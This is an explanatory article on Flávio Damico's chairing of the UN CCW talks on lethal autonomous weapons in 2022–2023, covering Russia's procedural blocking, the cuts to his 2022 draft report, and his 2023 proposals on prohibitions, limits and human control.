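# Flávio Soares Damico and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, 2022–2023

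## Who is Flávio Damico, and what could the chair of these talks do?

Flávio Soares Damico is a Brazilian career diplomat who chaired the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2022 and 2023. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and the Group can adopt a text only if no member state objects. Damico's chairmanship matters because the Group had agreed on nothing of substance in 2020 or 2021, but under him it adopted a thin report in 2022 and a fuller one in 2023. How much he contributed to that depends partly on a chair's powers, which are more limited than the title suggests.

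### A trade negotiator

Most of Damico's career had nothing to do with weapons. Senator Chico Rodrigues (2024) summarised it for the Brazilian Senate's foreign relations committee from a CV supplied by the foreign ministry. Damico was born in Rio Grande do Sul in 1960, studied economics there, and joined the diplomatic service in 1987. He ran the ministry's agriculture and commodities division from 2004 to 2008, then spent three years as minister-counsellor at the World Trade Organization. According to *Flávio Damico*, a profile by the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a think tank, he was responsible for agricultural negotiations and worked in the secretariat of the G-20, a coalition of developing countries in the trade talks that is separate from the G20 of large economies. He also wrote his thesis for the ministry's senior course about the coalition.

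From 2011 to 2016 he directed the ministry's department of interregional mechanisms. The CEBRI profile lists him as Brazil's sub-sherpa, roughly a deputy to the leader's personal negotiator, for BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and several similar groupings. So he had years of practice negotiating with Russian and Indian officials, whose governments were among the hardest to satisfy in the weapons talks.

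Damico was then posted to two embassies, Singapore from 2016 to 2019 and then Paraguay. In *Relatório de Gestão*, his report to the Senate on the Paraguay post, he wrote mostly about the shared Itaipu dam, the pandemic, trade and policing the border. The closest he came to weapons policy was reporting that the embassy had tried to help sell Paraguay six Brazilian Super Tucano military aircraft, which its government could not afford. The foreign ministry attributed his departure to routine rotation in its note in Senado Federal's *Avulso da MSF 69/2021* (2021).

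The public record does not show that Damico worked on disarmament before 2022, when he became Brazil's special representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms control forum in Geneva. Rodrigues lists no earlier disarmament post. His jobs in the ministry's UN division (1998–2000) and at the Geneva delegation (2001–04) may have touched on the subject, but the summary gives only titles and dates. He probably came to the Group as an experienced multilateral negotiator who was new to disarmament.

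He had little time to learn it, because the first session opened 24 days after he was designated chair. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the CCW's member states designated him on 11 February 2022 through a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline.

In 2024 President Lula's government nominated him as ambassador to Ecuador, where he had done his first foreign assignment, a traineeship, in 1988. A Senate committee approved him on 14 August by 13 votes to 1, and the full Senate approved him the same day by 47 to 1, with one abstention (Senado Federal, *Mensagem (SF) n° 24, de 2024*, 2024). In his opening statement at the hearing, he discussed drug trafficking, tariffs and direct flights (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). He did not bring up the weapons talks,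 but the hearing was about Ecuador.

### The treaty, the Group and the consensus rule

The CCW dates from the early 1980s. It is a framework treaty, and the limits on weapons are in separate protocols. One bans blinding lasers, for example, and another restricts landmines. States can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, which is why they took up autonomous weapons there. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

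The states that have joined the treaty, known as the High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. They first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. According to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running history by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, three informal expert meetings followed from 2014 to 2016. The 2016 Review Conference then decided to set up the Group, which first met in November 2017. All parties can attend, while states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaigners can attend only as observers. In 2022, 73 parties took part, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine.

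The High Contracting Parties decide what the Group may work on by giving it a mandate. Under the 2022 mandate, which the United Nations report reproduces in full, the Group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It could take the existing CCW protocols as an example and look at "other options related to the normative and operational framework", a phrase loose enough to cover almost any rule or practice. The mandate did not include an instruction to negotiate a treaty, but states that wanted one could cite the mention of protocols, and their opponents could cite the other options.

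Consensus here means adoption without objection. A state can let a text pass without liking it, but a single objection from any party blocks it, so in practice each of the 73 parties held a veto. The mandate applied this rule to the Group's work in general as well as to its report.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, carries the standard complaint that some states have used consensus as a veto "systematically over many years", and that the issue should move to a more democratic forum. A real argument for staying is that several of the states most able to build autonomous weapons belong to the CCW, and a rule they have accepted is more useful than one they voted against and then ignored. That argument gets weaker each year the Group produces nothing, because having those states in the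 forum is of limited use if they cannot agree.

### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

A munition might circle over an area for an hour, looking for the signals of an air defence radar, and dive on the first match. It is an autonomous weapon by the definition above because nobody approved that specific target at that moment, although an operator chose the area and launched the munition. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire is not an autonomous weapon, even if software does most of the flying.

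This is a working definition, and the Group had not agreed on one of its own. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Vincent Boulanin drops the word "lethal" in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He does so because lethality depends on how people use a weapon and what effect it has, not on its design. An autonomous weapon that only destroys vehicles raises many of the same questions.

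International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to all such weapons. Three of its rules come up constantly in the talks:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A weapon whose sensors cannot tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor will break this rule if someone releases it over farmland.
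- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. One army truck is a lawful target. The same truck parked beside a crowded market may not be, and that takes a judgement about value as well as recognition of an object.
- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do what is feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For the circling munition, a commander might restrict the search to an empty stretch of desert, set a short time limit and keep a way to abort.

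Autonomy causes difficulty mostly because the person responsible makes these judgements before or at activation, when the exact target, place and moment of the strike may still be unknown. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the more can change before it strikes. For example, a convoy of refugees may drive into a zone that was empty at launch.

One answer is the two-tier approach. According to Boulanin, most states could accept it as a possible way forward by 2022. The first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully or keep under human control, such as a system that changes its own target categories after launch in ways its operators cannot predict. The second tier regulates all other autonomous weapons. For example, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could stay in service if there were limits on where and for how long it runs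 in automatic mode, and if a sailor could switch it off.

States that agreed on two tiers could still disagree about what to put in each. Some states wanted the first tier only to restate what IHL already forbids, while others wanted it to go further on ethical and human rights grounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross and states such as Argentina and Palestine favoured prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, even those that might be able to comply with IHL. States also disagreed about whether the result should be a binding treaty or something non-binding, and a government could support the two tiers while opposing a treaty.

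### Where the talks stood in December 2021

The main thing the Group agreed on was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the High Contracting Parties endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans stay responsible for decisions to use them. The last one added was that human–machine interaction should ensure that any use complies with international law. The principles do not settle how much control a human must have, or at what point. Digital Watch notes that in 2019 the Group also listed the type and degree of human–machine interaction among the questions that needed more work.

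Two years of trying to answer such questions produced no agreed text. The 2020 sessions ended with a summary by the chair instead of a substantive report. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists the four options under discussion: a binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no further legal measures. The Group had listed much the same four in 2018.

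Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium chaired the 2021 talks and had about 20 working days over three sessions, far more than Damico would get. Many delegations offered compromise wording, but the draft still failed. Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of other states, particularly India and Cuba, that opposed most of the draft. Hertwig (2022), in the German journal *Vereinte Nationen*, blames Russia and the United States. The two are probably describing different failures. Boulanin is explaining why this draft failed, while Hertwig is writing about regulation as a whole, and the United States was among those arguing that existing law was enough. Pecsteen converted the draft into a chair's summary under his sole responsibility.

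The Review Conference of 13–17 December 2021 therefore had little to build on. Delegations had settled most of the new mandate informally behind closed doors, and it largely repeated the old one. They also cut the Group's time to ten days. Brazil was one of sixteen states that issued a joint statement condemning the abuse of consensus, which was aimed at Russia but did not name it. Damico, a Brazilian, became chair two months later. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* that the mandate "falls shockingly short of the outcome the world needs". Diplomats were not much happier, and according to Boulanin, expectations for 2022 were low from the start.

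### What the chair controls

The chair's most useful power is writing the first draft. Delegations then spend their time amending it, so an idea the chair included stays in unless someone objects. If the chair left an idea out, a delegation has to propose it and all the others have to accept it. The chair can also shape the draft by asking for ideas. Several states sent written proposals in 2022 at Damico's invitation, and the United Nations report lists ten working papers for the year.

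The chair also proposes the timetable. Damico's programme for 25–29 July 2022 had ten half-day meetings, and he reserved eight of them, or four days, entirely for arguing over the report's wording and adopting it. That left roughly a day for general discussion of the proposals. The split was sensible if the aim was to agree on a text, though it meant less time for the proposals.

The chair has more freedom with informal meetings. Damico could not add to the ten formal days, but he could call delegations together between sessions, and the United Nations report shows that he did so on six days in April and June 2022. The chair can also switch a formal session into informal mode, as Damico did in March 2022 when a procedural dispute with Russia had stalled the Group. The normal rules of procedure do not apply to informal meetings, so delegations can discuss substance even when they have not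 settled the formalities. However, these meetings have no official record, and nothing said in them counts as a decision.

In formal meetings the chair calls on speakers and rules on procedural objections. The Group borrows its rules from the CCW Review Conference, and the chair's powers are similar to those in other UN disarmament meetings. For example, under the provisional rules that the United Nations (2022) issued for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the president rules on points of order and has "complete control of the proceedings", subject to the rules themselves. Consensus limits that control, because a chair who rules against a delegation still needs that delegation not to object to a later decision.

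The states make the bigger decisions. The High Contracting Parties write the mandate and set the number of meeting days, the dates and the budget. A chair who thinks ten days too few, or the mandate too vague, can only ask the states to make changes next time. The Group itself has to adopt its agenda before formal work can proceed, so an unwilling state can delay the talks at the start. The Group also has to adopt the report. If it refuses, the chair can publish a summary in his own name, as Pecsteen did, which keeps the ideas in circulation but commits no government to them.

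## How did Damico handle Russia's objections in 2022, and what became of his first draft?

Damico kept the talks going in 2022 by working around Russia's procedural objections and giving way on the content of his report. When Russia blocked the agenda in March, he moved the session into informal mode. In July he twice refused to let Russia exclude campaigners. On the last day, he cut nearly everything new from his draft report because Russia and a few others would not accept it, and the Group adopted what was left.

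### March: two days on the agenda

The first session opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most delegations condemned the invasion in their opening statements. Russia asked for a postponement. According to Boulanin, it argued, among other things, that Western sanctions had stopped some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva, and called this discrimination. Russia also refused to let the Group adopt its agenda.

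Acheson (2022) collected the replies in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror*, for Reaching Critical Will's newsletter. Germany said the trip was less convenient but still possible, so Russia had chosen to leave its experts at home. Switzerland said its travel restrictions would not keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom recalled that Covid rules had kept it and a few other states away from the Review Conference in December 2021 without holding up the meeting. This reply is probably the hardest to answer, because that meeting was held under the same treaty only three months earlier. Portugal thought the talks had a different problem with inclusion, because only three women had spoken on the first day and only one of them represented a state.

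After two days of this, Damico moved the remaining three days into informal mode. This got around Russia's veto on the agenda and let delegations discuss proposals, but the webcast and recording stopped. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia*, the campaign asked for the stream to continue and Damico supported the request, but Russia blocked it. Only campaigners who were in Geneva could follow the discussion, and Acheson had to report it second-hand.

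It was still probably the right decision, since the Group had only ten days that year and had already lost two. The EU (2022) credited his "skilful leadership" for the start of substantive work, though it deeply regretted the informal mode. Russia mostly stayed silent for the three days and spoke only to answer remarks about Ukraine. That made the discussion easier, but it also meant that nobody tested the proposals against objections from the state most likely to block them.

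Damico also circulated a list of guiding questions in March. He issued it as a non-paper, a document with no official status, so the Group did not have to adopt it. A few delegations welcomed it as a way to focus later discussion.

### April to June: deciding who would write the text

Damico then held three rounds of online meetings. In April, delegations discussed problems in applying international law, possible prohibitions and regulations, and legal reviews, in which a state itself checks whether a new weapon is lawful. They discussed human control, ethics and accountability in early June, and risks and good practices in late June.

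Delegations mainly disagreed about what to adopt that year. The United States and five allies had proposed voluntary "principles and good practices", which Australia called a "realistic deliverable". In *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward*, Acheson (2022) reports Palestine's objection that nobody can work out good practices for a weapon before it exists. The Philippines suggested that Damico "marry" the American text with a roadmap towards a new protocol.

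The United Kingdom raised a more basic doubt, asking which features of a weapon, apart from its autonomous function, would make it automatically unlawful. New Zealand answered with the example of the Claymore mine, which the Mine Ban Treaty permits only when a person sets it off by command. The treaty restricts how the mine is used without banning it, and New Zealand thought states could treat autonomous weapons similarly, because software can change how they operate. According to Acheson and Pytlak (2022), in *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability*, New Zealand also asked in June whether the Americans' own wording on inherently unlawful weapons could become a general prohibition. If it could, the two camps were closer on content than on legal form.

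By the end of June, China and the Philippines wanted Damico to write a text that drew on all the proposals. The United States praised his work but complained that other delegations were contributing so little, and said it would be unfair to make the chair a substitute for them. According to Varella and Pytlak (2022), in *Building a foundation to protect humanity*, Damico replied that he would do the "heavy lifting", but states could redirect whatever he wrote. He said he was prone to be daring because he believed new norms were needed. He also asked whether it was better to have a good norm that few states follow or a very bad one that all of them follow, a choice much like the one he had to make a month later.

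### The ten proposals

Boulanin divides the ten working papers by whether their sponsors thought existing international humanitarian law was enough. The sponsors of three papers thought it was. The United Kingdom wanted a manual on applying the law, the American-led group wanted the voluntary practices it had proposed, and Russia wanted the Group to concentrate on how existing law applies.

The other seven papers called for new limits. Boulanin counts five of them as calls for a binding instrument:

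- a set of treaty elements from Chile and Mexico
- a roadmap towards a new protocol, from Argentina and nine others
- a draft Protocol VI, from eleven mostly Latin American, African and Asian states
- a paper from 23 states, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Switzerland
- a paper that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement

In their papers, China and a group of European states that included France and Germany proposed two tiers without expressly demanding a treaty. China's prohibited tier was very narrow, because China insisted that a weapon have all five of these features: it would have to be lethal, operate without human intervention, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and evolve by itself. Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality because it could leave room for non-lethal autonomous weapons.

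According to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*, every proposal except Russia's recommended both prohibitions and regulations. That is a generous reading of the British and American papers, which dealt with voluntary measures. But the American delegation said its proposal and the two-tier approach were compatible, so Russia was more isolated than Boulanin's division suggests.

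### What Damico put in the draft

Damico circulated a draft report before the second session opened on 25 July. Its conclusions included most of the points on which treaty supporters and the European group agreed. According to Boulanin, paragraphs 17 and 18 dealt with possible limits and requirements for the design and use of autonomous weapons. In paragraph 19, Damico tried to clarify what human involvement IHL requires, whether as human control or human judgement. Paragraph 20 covered states' responsibility for internationally wrongful acts, meaning breaches of their legal obligations.

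On the second day, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 told the Group that the draft's central paragraphs gave states a chance to recognise two practical requirements (Moyes 2022, *Comments by Richard Moyes*). Operators must understand what will trigger a strike, including things they do not mean to hit, and must limit the area and duration of use enough to make real legal judgements. For a munition that searches for radar signals, this would mean knowing what else emits a similar signal and ending the search before the commander's information goes out of date. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022) lists three areas of common ground in the draft: IHL requires human judgement and control suited to the context, some autonomous weapons must never be used, and the rest need limits and concrete measures against their risks.

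In paragraph 15 of his draft, Damico called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for the issue, wording that the European group had proposed. In its 2019 guiding principles, the Group had called it "an" appropriate forum. Campaigners objected to the change because "an" left room for a treaty process elsewhere. The United States did not support the change either, and Moyes (2022), in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely*, says the argument wasted half a day.

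Some states criticized the main paragraphs because they wanted stronger rules. *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson, 2022) reports that Ireland said declaring illegal weapons illegal would satisfy neither the mandate nor the public. Pakistan disliked the language on reducing risk because it implied that states could use these weapons lawfully, which the Group had not settled. Those disagreements were about wording or ambition. Boulanin describes the discussion as generally constructive, but says Russia, Cuba and to some extent India remained critical of most of the text.

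### Russia's reasons

On substance, Russia argued that neither international humanitarian law nor the principles of humanity justified the "imposition of restrictive regimes" on autonomous weapons (Acheson 2022, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*). Russia's working paper covered the application of existing law and the supposed benefits of the weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Russia also argued that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that machines cannot panic. Cuba replied that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing.

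In a later statement, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that IHL applies fully to these weapons and "does not need to be modernized or adapted". It opposed "artificial prohibitions", artificial deadlines and any attempt to prejudge the outcome of the talks. The United Kingdom also thought existing law was adequate. Russia's view explains why it would want paragraphs 17 and 18 removed, but not why it spent so much of the week on who could speak and how the report should describe March.

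### The last two days

On 28 July Russia asked for the report to record that nobody had objected to meeting informally in March, although almost every other delegation had spent two days objecting. Russia also wanted the report to state that the Group had discussed substance only on 25 and 26 July. When the United States suggested explaining that Russia had blocked the agenda, Russia objected, according to Acheson (2022), in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*.

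Neither side got everything it wanted in the adopted text, which the United Nations published. It contains no claim that everyone agreed to meet informally, but also no explanation of why they did so. It lists only 25 and 26 July as dates for discussion of the main agenda item, as Russia wanted.

The same day, Russia and India interrupted a campaigner who was commenting on the draft, arguing that civil society could not speak about text that states were negotiating. Austria, Mexico, the United States and many others defended the speaker, and Damico ruled that the campaigner's organisation could continue.

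He spent much of 29 July in private consultations with delegations, including Russia's. At 17:15, less than an hour before the formal meeting was due to end, he presented a new draft without the sections on prohibitions and regulations. It also dropped a previously agreed reference to the risks of autonomous weapons. The interpreters then had to leave, so the Group moved to a room without webcasting or recording.

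Russia immediately demanded that campaigners leave too, arguing that the meeting was now informal. Acheson (2022) points out in *Road to nowhere* that NGOs had attended similar late meetings when the Group adopted its reports in 2018 and 2019. Canada, Pakistan, South Africa, the United States and others supported the campaigners. Damico upheld his ruling from the day before and the campaigners stayed, though the issue returned in May 2023, when observers were excluded.

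Stop Killer Robots says Russia then refused any amendment to the new text, even to fix grammatical errors. The United Nations report describes the text as adopted "as orally amended", so states made at least some changes. They had to choose between a thin report and no report, and they adopted the thin one at 22:00.

### What survived

The table compares the first draft, as Boulanin, Moyes, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots described it, with the conclusions that states adopted.

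| Subject | Damico's first draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Some autonomous weapons must never be used | None. Paragraph 17 lists an option that "prohibits and regulates" among the proposals discussed |
| Limits on other weapons | Limits and requirements for design and use | None |
| Human control | Needed to comply with IHL, with some detail on what it involves | No mention. Under paragraph 19, people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL |
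| State responsibility | States are responsible for internationally wrongful acts | Kept, in paragraph 19 |
| Risks | Acknowledged, with measures to reduce them | No mention |
| Forum | The CCW is "the appropriate forum" | No such statement |

State responsibility probably stayed in the text because it was already law. Cuba had also pressed for it that week, complaining that the Russian and European papers concentrated on individual responsibility. The final paragraph covers both states and individuals, so neither Cuba nor Russia had much reason to object.

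In the rest of the conclusions, states repeated the mandate (paragraph 16) and affirmed that international law and ethical perspectives should continue to guide the Group (paragraph 18). Most of the options in paragraph 17 were already on the Group's list in 2018.

Paragraph 20 recommends another year of work. Most delegations had wanted the next mandate to reflect the two-tier approach, but the recommendation largely repeats the old one. The one notable change is that the Group would "intensify the consideration" of proposals rather than just consider them. The recommendation also leaves open whether to meet for 20 days in 2023, as Germany proposed, or 10, as Russia wanted.

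### Who got the blame

Very little of the criticism targeted Damico. The ICRC praised his "tireless efforts" but complained that the conclusions neither acknowledged the specific challenges of autonomous weapons nor gave direction on how to address them. Boulanin judges that the Group got a report "at the cost of substantive conclusions", and notes that many delegations had welcomed the chair's attempts at compromise.

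Moyes called the original draft "succinct but valuable" and blamed Russia for its loss. He was also annoyed with Norway, the Netherlands and Germany, which had national commitments to act on autonomous weapons but kept insisting on a forum where Russia could stop them. He asked whether it made sense to spend over $300,000 on meetings where states agreed only that the meetings had taken place. Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a "failed forum" and said that states insisting on staying there were now complicit in the deadlock.

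The campaigners had some reason to go easy on Damico, who had just defended their right to attend the talks. His handling of the last day is open to criticism, because he negotiated the cuts in private and showed them to the whole Group when it was too late to reverse them. He could have published the original draft as a chair's summary, as Pecsteen had done in 2021. But Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* already includes the version of 25 July, so a summary would have added little except the chair's name. The Group would also have gone a third year without agreeing on anything of substance. The adopted report did not contain much more substance, but it did give states an agreed recommendation to continue.

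Pressure to take the issue outside the CCW grew in the autumn. In October, Austria delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 70 states, including the United States. Boulanin notes that its immediate aim was not to start a separate process. In November, the CCW's member states decided that the Group should continue. They scheduled ten days of meetings for March and May 2023 (United Nations, 2023), which was the length Russia wanted.

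They also chose Damico to chair again. Moyes had doubted that Brazil would want another year after the experience of 2022, or that any other state would be "clamouring for the job". The lack of competition may have made it easier for Damico to stay on.

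## How did Damico propose to regulate autonomy in weapons?

To avoid the dispute over prohibitions, Damico suggested in March 2023 that states make promises about how they develop and use autonomous weapons, instead of first agreeing which weapons to ban. The draft report he circulated in May was more conventional. It contained one prohibition, on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and control, and limits on other autonomous weapons. Much of the wording closely matches a proposal led by the United States, which did not want a treaty.

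### The March session

Delegations had ten proposals from 2022 and five new papers to discuss. Varella (2023) writes in *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* that Damico asked delegations at an online meeting in February to present the proposals, compare them and then look for common themes. This time the Group adopted its agenda on the first day.

Austria, Palestine and Pakistan used their new papers to call for binding rules. Austria and Palestine also wanted to prohibit weapons that target people. The American-led group rewrote its voluntary practices as draft articles. Russia submitted a paper about its own armed forces. According to Stop Killer Robots' *States make progress on policy at UN discussions* (2023), Russia accepted the need for controls on targets, duration, area and scale. But it wanted each state to set its own standards.

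In *Closing Remarks of the Chair* on 10 March, Damico (2023) reported how many speakers had addressed each topic and where he thought they stood. He called the assessment "brief and imperfect".

| Topic | Speakers | Damico's reading of the room |
|---|---|---|
| Characterising the weapons | 57 | A working definition would be hard to agree on, but many delegations want to describe functions |
| Applying IHL, including prohibitions and regulations | 44 | IHL applies fully, but states disagree about whether it is enough |
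| Human control and ethics | 29 | States increasingly see control as dependent on context |
| Responsibility and accountability | 20 | Close enough for some conclusions that year |
| Legal reviews | 39 | All the proposals stress them, but states disagree about common standards |
| Risk mitigation and confidence-building | 22 | Much common ground on testing, training and predictability |

Damico guessed that fewer delegations spoke as the week went on because the topics became more specific and delegates were tired. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how much states cared about each topic. Legal reviews are the exception, because 39 delegations spoke about them even though they were the fifth topic discussed.

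Damico said the two-tier approach had wide support and that its supporters still had to work out which systems or functions make a weapon incompatible with IHL. He also reported that some delegations, which he did not name, feared a ban would stigmatise new technology and saw no clear technical basis for deciding what to prohibit.

*Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023) reports that Russia would prohibit a weapon only on clear evidence that no use of it could ever comply with IHL. Many weapons already operate with a high level of autonomy, so Russia reasoned that any autonomous weapon might be lawful somewhere. Israel went further and argued that IHL does not require human control at all.

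### A promise instead of a ban

Damico thought the lack of a shared definition was making this dispute worse. States could not easily prohibit a category of weapon when they disagreed about what belonged in it. He therefore suggested a general commitment, based on IHL, "not to develop and use systems whose operations humans cannot control or supervise".

States would make further commitments about the weapons they kept. They would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and make sure that people could intervene or deactivate a weapon in time. They could also promise to reduce unintended bias in the system and automation bias, which is the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily. Damico presented this as his own attempt to reframe the discussion and said it was up to states to choose the framework.

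The main advantage is that states could begin without an agreed definition. Suppose two governments disagree about whether a ship's automatic defence gun is an autonomous weapon. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, they would have to settle that question to know whether the gun was legal. Damico's commitment would let both promise to keep the gun under supervision without agreeing on the label. It would also ease the worry about stigma somewhat, because states would not be banning a technology.

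However, the argument about definitions would probably return as one about what "control or supervise" means. Damico called the weapons he had in mind "fully autonomous/uncontrollable systems/unacceptable systems", but these terms mean different things. Earlier in the same remarks, he described fully autonomous weapons as ones designed to allow no human intervention. A munition that nobody can recall after launch might fit that description, yet its operator could reasonably claim to control it by choosing where and when it searches.

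Under a narrow reading, governments could keep the promise while giving up almost nothing. France wanted to prohibit only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Acheson objects that such weapons arguably cannot exist, because people always develop, deploy or use them within some chain of command. The word "supervise" could also weaken the promise, because a government might count someone watching a screen as a supervisor even if that person had no time to stop a strike.

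Other states would also find the promise hard to check. They could look for a banned type of weapon, but to show that a government cannot supervise a particular munition, they might need the munition's software, operating procedures and training records. The general commitment also does not restrict controllable weapons that target people, although states could restrict those through the limits on targets.

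Damico's proposal is still close in substance to the two-tier approach, since a promise never to use uncontrollable weapons prohibits their use. His version might be easier for a hesitant government to accept, which matters in a forum where every party has a veto. But a government that rejects all new restrictions, as Russia did, has the same reason to reject the promise.

### Human control, accountability and legal reviews

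Damico said the possible loss of human agency sets autonomous weapons apart from other weapons. In his opening remarks that week, he listed the purposes the Group had given to human control in earlier years: complying with international law, keeping humans responsible and keeping weapons within a responsible chain of command. Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) quotes the list.

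Some delegations complained that the concept of human control was too vague. Damico responded by specifying what adequate control involves, including limits on time and space. He also noted that delegations often treat the ability to deactivate a weapon as an adequate form of control. That ability seems insufficient on its own, because an operator who can switch a weapon off may still not know what it is about to hit.

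The Group had already agreed in 2022 that states are responsible for their wrongful acts. Damico next wanted to examine how the distinctive features of autonomous weapons might let someone evade responsibility. For example, a commander might blame the software, and its developer might blame the commander for using it in the wrong place. He promised to collect practical accountability measures from the proposals, some of which covered reporting violations and ensuring prosecutions.

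He was more cautious about legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state to conduct its own, but some delegations wanted international standards and oversight. Damico suggested that states start by voluntarily sharing best practices, while respecting military and commercial secrets, and let a common standard emerge. This would be easy for states, but they could share their most flattering examples and withhold the rest. In its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), Pakistan objected to giving legitimacy to national measures that nobody can verify.

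These suggestions are not Brazil's national position. Before Damico became chair, Brazil had joined Chile and Mexico in calling for prohibitions on weapons that lack human control, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). In its *Working paper* (2025), Brazil reaffirmed its commitment to a legally binding instrument and supported the two-tier approach. In his March remarks, Damico left open whether his proposed commitments would be binding.

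### What he put in the May draft

Damico consulted delegations online on 20 April and 2 May. His draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) is dated 6 May, nine days before the second session. He called its main provisions "elements for possible measures and other options", so even the paragraphs with the word "must" would not have created treaty obligations.

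Damico began with scope. Under paragraph 18, states would judge weapons by the function the technology performs, whatever that technology is. Paragraph 19 covers weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. This is very close to a working definition, which Damico had warned two months earlier would be hard to agree on. The ICRC says states widely supported this functional approach, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still describes the weapons in much the same way. However, Sri Lanka (2023) worried that a human intervention with no real effect on the decision might take a weapon outside the scope.

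Paragraph 20 contains the prohibition. States must not deploy or use these weapons if people cannot anticipate and control their effects in attacks, as IHL requires in the circumstances. Under paragraph 21, states must build in measures "where appropriate" to make that possible:

- (a) controls or limits on the types of target
- (b) controls or limits on duration, area and scale, including mechanisms that make the weapon destroy or deactivate itself
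- (c) clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off
- (d) steps to make the system sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable

In paragraphs 22 to 24, on people's role, Damico proposed that human–machine interaction must be consistent with international law, and that those responsible for using a weapon must be able to interrupt, disable or otherwise control it "where feasible". States should keep the weapon within a responsible chain of command, train its users, design it so that investigators can attribute responsibility, and have ways to report and investigate incidents. He did not use the phrase "human control" in paragraphs 18 to 28, although he had emphasized it heavily in March.

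Under the remaining paragraphs, legal reviewers would look at a weapon's technical performance, intended use and possible targets, and states could exchange best practices, as Damico had suggested. States should also consider the risks of civilian casualties and unintended engagements, include ethics reviews in research, and reduce automation bias and unintended bias in AI.

The text has two tiers, with a prohibition in paragraph 20 and regulations after it. But the prohibition depends on the circumstances of each use, so the same weapon could be lawful on one mission and prohibited on the next. The prohibition also omits development, which Damico had included in his March commitment. Sri Lanka asked him to correct the omission.

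### An illustration: a munition that hunts radars

In this invented case, a commander has a munition that can circle for two hours and dive on any signal matching its stored profile of an air defence radar. She believes an enemy radar is in a valley 50 kilometres long, which also contains a civilian airport. In tests, the munition sometimes mistook an airport radar for a military one.

The munition falls within paragraph 19, because nobody approves the target after launch. If the commander lets it search the whole valley for two hours, she probably cannot anticipate what it will hit. Paragraph 20 would therefore prohibit the attack.

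She could change the plan using the measures in paragraph 21. She loads only the profile of the radar she is looking for. She limits the search to 15 minutes and to ten kilometres at the far end of the valley, and sets the munition to destroy itself if it finds nothing. An operator has a tested procedure for switching off the attack function, and engineers have checked the sensor against the signals it is likely to meet in that area. With these limits, the attack might comply with paragraph 20.

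Some difficulties remain. If the enemy jammed the radio link, the operator could not abort, and the commander could argue that keeping control was no longer "feasible" under paragraph 23. The radar might also be parked beside a clinic. The munition can recognise the radar but cannot assess the likely harm to patients, so the commander would have to know about the clinic before launch.

### Comparison with two state proposals

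Damico's wording most closely matches *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States submitted with the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. That paper has almost the same wording for the test of whether people can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, and for the limits on targets, duration, area and scale. Damico probably chose this language because the United States and the United Kingdom already supported it, and Russia had accepted similar kinds of limits in its own paper.

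Pakistan's proposal shows how much further a treaty could go.

| Subject | Damico's draft | American-led articles | Pakistan's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Elements for possible measures | No new legal obligations | Binding protocol to the CCW |
| Main prohibition | Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and control in the circumstances | Weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully | Weapons without human control over the decision to use force, among others |
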